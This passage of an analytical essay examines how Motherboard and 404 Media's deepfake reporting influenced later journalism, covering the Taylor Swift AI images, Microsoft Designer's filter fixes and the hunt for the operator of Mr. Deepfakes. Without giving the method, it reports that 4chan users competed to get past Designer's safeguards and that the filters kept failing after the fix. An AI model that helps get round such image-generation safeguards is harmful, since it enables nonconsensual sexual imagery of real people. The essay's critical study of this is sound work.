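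The 2024 forecast is harder to test because Cole and Maiberg did not say what would count as "far worse". They correctly predicted that the images would not stop. The images also continued after Grok mass-produced sexual images of children, which may have been the worse event. That doesn't refute the forecast, because they said only that a worse event was necessary to end the images.

In the 2024 404 Media podcast episode *This is It. The Deepfake Reckoning*, Cole and Maiberg also discussed the danger that a coming clampdown on AI and social media might go too far and affect everyone. Free-speech advocates now make a similar complaint about the 48-hour rule, which they say invites misuse and censorship. The rule gives platforms an incentive to delete too much, because they risk a fine for leaving an image up but face no penalty under the Act for deleting something lawful.

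Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the ban. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun nudify apps and those who use them, but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional. In August a federal appeals panel held in another case that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they show no real child. Deepfakes show real people, so that ruling doesn't settle how far a state may go in banning the tools that make them.

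## What later journalism took from this reporting

Motherboard published first, but that doesn't prove it influenced anyone, because the user "deepfakes" posted in public and another reporter might well have found him within weeks. Better evidence of influence would be writers crediting Cole, scholars or lawyers citing the articles, reporters copying Motherboard's methods, or companies changing a product because of a story.

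### Credit and citations

Journalists often credit Cole with the discovery, though not always accurately. In 2020, MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* began with Cole finding the Reddit user and sounding the alarm, but dated this to 2018 instead of December 2017. Science Friday gave the correct year when it introduced Cole in 2026. The MIT Technology Review article also differed from Cole's work in emphasis, acknowledging that most deepfakes were still pornographic but focusing on other uses, such as a documentary that disguised 23 people to protect them from persecution in Chechnya.

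In *Deep Fakes* (2018), the law professor Danielle Citron called Motherboard's January headline a "spot-on" reaction to the videos. She also quoted a phrase about people "doing and saying things they never did", which matches a line in Cole's December article. Citron called the sex videos "just the tip of the iceberg" and warned of a crisis for democracy and national security. Cole's complaint about commentators who gave too little attention to sex and consent only partly fits Citron, because the paper's first section covers harm to individuals, including damaged careers and stalkers' use of fakes.

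Citron's article shows that a legal scholar read Motherboard and used its words, but not that any law resulted from the reporting. Lawmakers also had the fakes themselves to respond to. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024), Congressman Joe Morelle used the controversy over fake images of Swift to promote a bill he had first introduced in December 2022.

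Researchers cite Cole for a narrower purpose. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) lists the 2017 article beside work by two other reporters as evidence that journalists and lawmakers had noticed r/deepfakes. Its findings come from original data, including 1,256 threads from the subreddit and more than 26,000 posts from the Mr. Deepfakes forum. In the forum's market for commissions, 98.5 percent of demand was for nonconsensual pornography. This is consistent with Cole's account of makers' motives, although a high figure is to be expected on a pornographic site. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) also studies that market first-hand, so scholars could cite Cole for the origin of deepfakes without relying on her for information about the makers.

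### Tracing the Taylor Swift images

In 2017, Motherboard reported on deepfakes by reading the forums where people made and shared them, and then questioning the makers. In the 2018 essay for VICE, Cole described finding the user "out in the virtual wide open". A reporter who already knows these forums can recognise their output when it turns up elsewhere, as happened in January 2024.

On January 24, sexual AI images of Taylor Swift flooded X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. In On the Media's *Not an Internet Error*, a 2024 radio interview, Cole credited Emanuel Maiberg with tracing the images. Maiberg recognised from their look where they had come from and which tool had made them.

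Maiberg and Cole then reported that they had seen the same images in a Telegram group a day before the images spread widely on X. The group was devoted to abusive images of women, and its members used tools including Microsoft's free image generator, Designer. Members joked that the attention might get the group shut down.

The earlier posts are good evidence that the images passed through the group before they went viral, but weaker evidence of who made them or with what tool. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to the forum 4chan, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. Users there had spent weeks competing daily to get past the safeguards on popular image generators, including Designer. 404 Media's follow-up named both 4chan and Telegram. Other researchers, quoted in NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images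 of Taylor Swift spread on social media*, were 90 percent confident that diffusion models had made the images, but did not try to trace the images. Microsoft said it could not confirm that the images on X came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*.

Other outlets quickly repeated 404 Media's tracing of the images to Microsoft Designer, but with less caution. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quoted Maiberg and Cole at length to illustrate a wider pattern of people organising harassment on Telegram and spreading it on X. The two reporters had written that the Telegram group used Microsoft's tool, but Platformer stated as fact that Designer had created the images. VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* credited 404 Media with the tracing. The AI Incident Database's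 *Microsoft Designer* page now lists the product as a developer in the incident, which is more certainty than the public evidence supports.

### What companies changed

Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within hours of the story gaining traction, according to Platformer. On Friday, January 26, the company told 404 Media that it was investigating and that people who repeatedly broke its rules could lose access. VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE (2024), both citing 404 Media, reported that by Monday, January 29, Microsoft had added further protections, including stronger filtering of the text that users type.

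A Microsoft employee later produced evidence that Designer's safeguards still failed after the repair, and the company blocked more prompts a few days later, according to Neowin's *Designer ai*. The Telegram channel kept sharing images of real people made with other tools, Columbia Journalism Review noted, citing 404 Media's reporting.

404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* presented the changes as a result of the site's reporting. That is probably partly right. The reporters named the product, which gave Microsoft something specific to fix, while most of the public anger was directed at X. But Swift's fans were also campaigning, and the White House had called the images alarming. Maiberg acknowledged such pressure that week in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, writing that AI companies would take safeguards seriously only if they chose to or if regulators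 or "an army of Taylor Swift stans with pitchforks" forced them to. He also argued that the people who run these companies "buckle" under public scrutiny. Microsoft's response fits that claim, but Swift is one of the world's most famous women, so her case is weak evidence of what companies do for anyone else.

Other newsrooms have had similar results without a celebrity:

- **Payments:** Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that accounts on a large video game marketplace were secretly collecting money for a nudify service. The marketplace suspended the sellers and said it had referred accounts to legal authorities.
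- **App stores:** Apple and Google removed 43 face-swapping apps after Indicator told them about an audit that had found the apps could produce nonconsensual nudes. The unsafe apps in the audit had tens of millions of downloads.

In both cases the company acted on a specific list of accounts or apps, so the link between the story and the change is fairly clear. Neither case shows that Bellingcat or Indicator learned this method from Motherboard. The closest precedent in Cole's reporting is from 2018, when Twitter suspended a deepfake account within hours of her asking about it.

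### The search for the operator of Mr. Deepfakes

Several newsrooms tried to find out who ran Mr. Deepfakes. The German magazine Der Spiegel said in January 2025 that it had identified the person. When the site announced its closure that May, 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* mentioned Der Spiegel's claim but still described the operator as anonymous.

On May 7, Bellingcat (2025) reported that its joint investigation with the Danish outlets Tjekdet and Politiken and with the CBC had identified a Canadian pharmacist as "a major figure" behind the site. Bellingcat had traced years of online activity and linked several online personas to him. CBC reporters carried out surveillance in Canada, including stakeouts.

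Cole, who was not part of this investigation, praised the four organisations in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that week and said it took "serious nerves of steel" to confront a man at work and in his car. Like Motherboard, they started from what makers had posted online. But Motherboard interviewed the user "deepfakes" without revealing his identity, while the 2025 team set out to name the person behind a set of accounts. Bellingcat also had its own long experience of open-source investigation, which uses publicly available records and online traces, so there is no good reason to credit Motherboard with the method.

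It is also unclear whether the reporting led the site to close. Bellingcat argued that the closure "seems related" to its work because it came soon after the man was asked for comment. In its later entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Bellingcat*, the group left out "seems" and wrote that the site shut down permanently after he was approached.

The journalist Laurie Segall has a rival claim to credit for the closure. She spent three years investigating the site and confronted its owner in Markham, Ontario, which helped shut it down, according to Griffith (2026) in *Reporter Spent Years Tracking Down the Man Behind a Deepfake Porn Website*. The site's notice attributed the closure to a lost service provider and lost data. These explanations could all be partly true, because an operator who knew that reporters had found him would have had less reason to look for a new provider. But Bellingcat's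 argument rests on the timing of the closure, which the new federal law could also explain.

### Cole's CBC series and the Koltai interview

Cole, who had earlier hosted a CBC series about Pornhub, returned to deepfakes in 2026 as the host of *Understood: Deepfake Porn Empire*, a four-part CBC podcast. In *New Podcast Alert*, she described the series as covering the rise of deepfake porn over decades, the targets who fight back and what it would take to stop the abuse.

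The first episode, "The Dawn of Fake Porn", begins in the 1990s, when a man who called himself "Lux Lucre" ran two groups for fake celebrity nudes on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Cole said she learned a lot from making the episode, including about him. Motherboard's early reports had traced deepfakes back to Reddit forums for Photoshopped stills, so the episode extends the history back by about two decades. It also supports Cole's view that demand came before the technology, though two Usenet groups are too little evidence to judge how large the demand was.

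In "So You've Been Deepfaked", Cole talks to Taylor, who found out while at university that someone had targeted her with AI images. Taylor's search for the harasser uncovered his other targets and led to the site Mr. Deepfakes. Cole's announcement describes the site's targets as "everyone from celebrities to everyday people". The site officially allowed only celebrities, so either the rule was poorly enforced or Cole was using "everyday people" loosely.

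The third episode, "The Notorious D.P.F.K.S.", follows the hunt for the operator through Cole's interviews with the investigative journalist Ida Herskind, the open-source specialist Zakaria Hameed and Bellingcat's Ross Higgins. The finale covers the CBC reporters' stakeouts and their work inside hospitals, then legal and social experts discuss what happens now that the site has gone. Cole contributes the interviews and puts the investigators' work into a longer history.

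In January 2026, Cole also interviewed Kolina Koltai of Bellingcat for the 404 Media podcast. They discussed how to investigate the administrators of these sites, a recent case in which Koltai had uncovered the man behind two of them, and "why it's up to journalists to find these guys", according to 404 Media's *Unmasking Deepfakes Kingpins (with Kolina Koltai)*.

Sophie Compton, one of the filmmakers behind the documentary *Another Body*, has given one reason why journalists and targets had to identify the makers of deepfakes themselves. She said in Dazed that police were "completely ill-equipped" for online crime and that she knew of no victim who had had a good experience with them. In the film, two targets, known as Taylor and Julia, work out who made the fakes of them. Compton was describing the period before the Take It Down Act. American prosecutors have since won convictions and seized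 websites, so journalists and targets in the United States no longer do this work alone.

### Independent work and the risk of publicity

Others besides Cole saw the abuse coming. Renee DiResta, then research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said after the Swift images that people who followed the technology had warned for years, in many panels and articles, that harassment and revenge porn would be its most significant abuse. Platformer, which quoted DiResta, also praised Kat Tenbarge of NBC for "essential work on this beat", including reporting on deepfake makers who took requests on Discord. Tenbarge's stories, Segall's search and the targets' own investigations make it hard to trace later coverage to a single article from 2017.

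Coverage may also have helped deepfake makers by advertising the tools. Timmerman and colleagues found that activity on r/deepfakes peaked in January 2018, at roughly ten times the typical monthly level later seen on the Mr. Deepfakes forum. But their archive starts on December 14, 2017, three days after Cole's first article, so they could not compare activity before and after it. The peak also coincided with the release of FakeApp. Later newcomers could find the tools through YouTube rather than the press. More than half of the 30 deepfake tutorials the researchers sampled there linked directly to DeepFaceLab or its live-video offshoot, which in turn linked to the Mr. Deepfakes forum.

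The Swift coverage carried a more specific risk, which was teaching readers how to get around the filters in Microsoft's Designer. 404 Media explained the method in outline, and Columbia Journalism Review repeated the explanation. The 4chan users already knew it because they had been competing at it for weeks, but many readers of the news did not. Naming Designer was clearly useful, since Microsoft then tightened its restrictions. Repeating the workaround was much less useful, because Microsoft could have received the details privately and readers could understand the failure without them.
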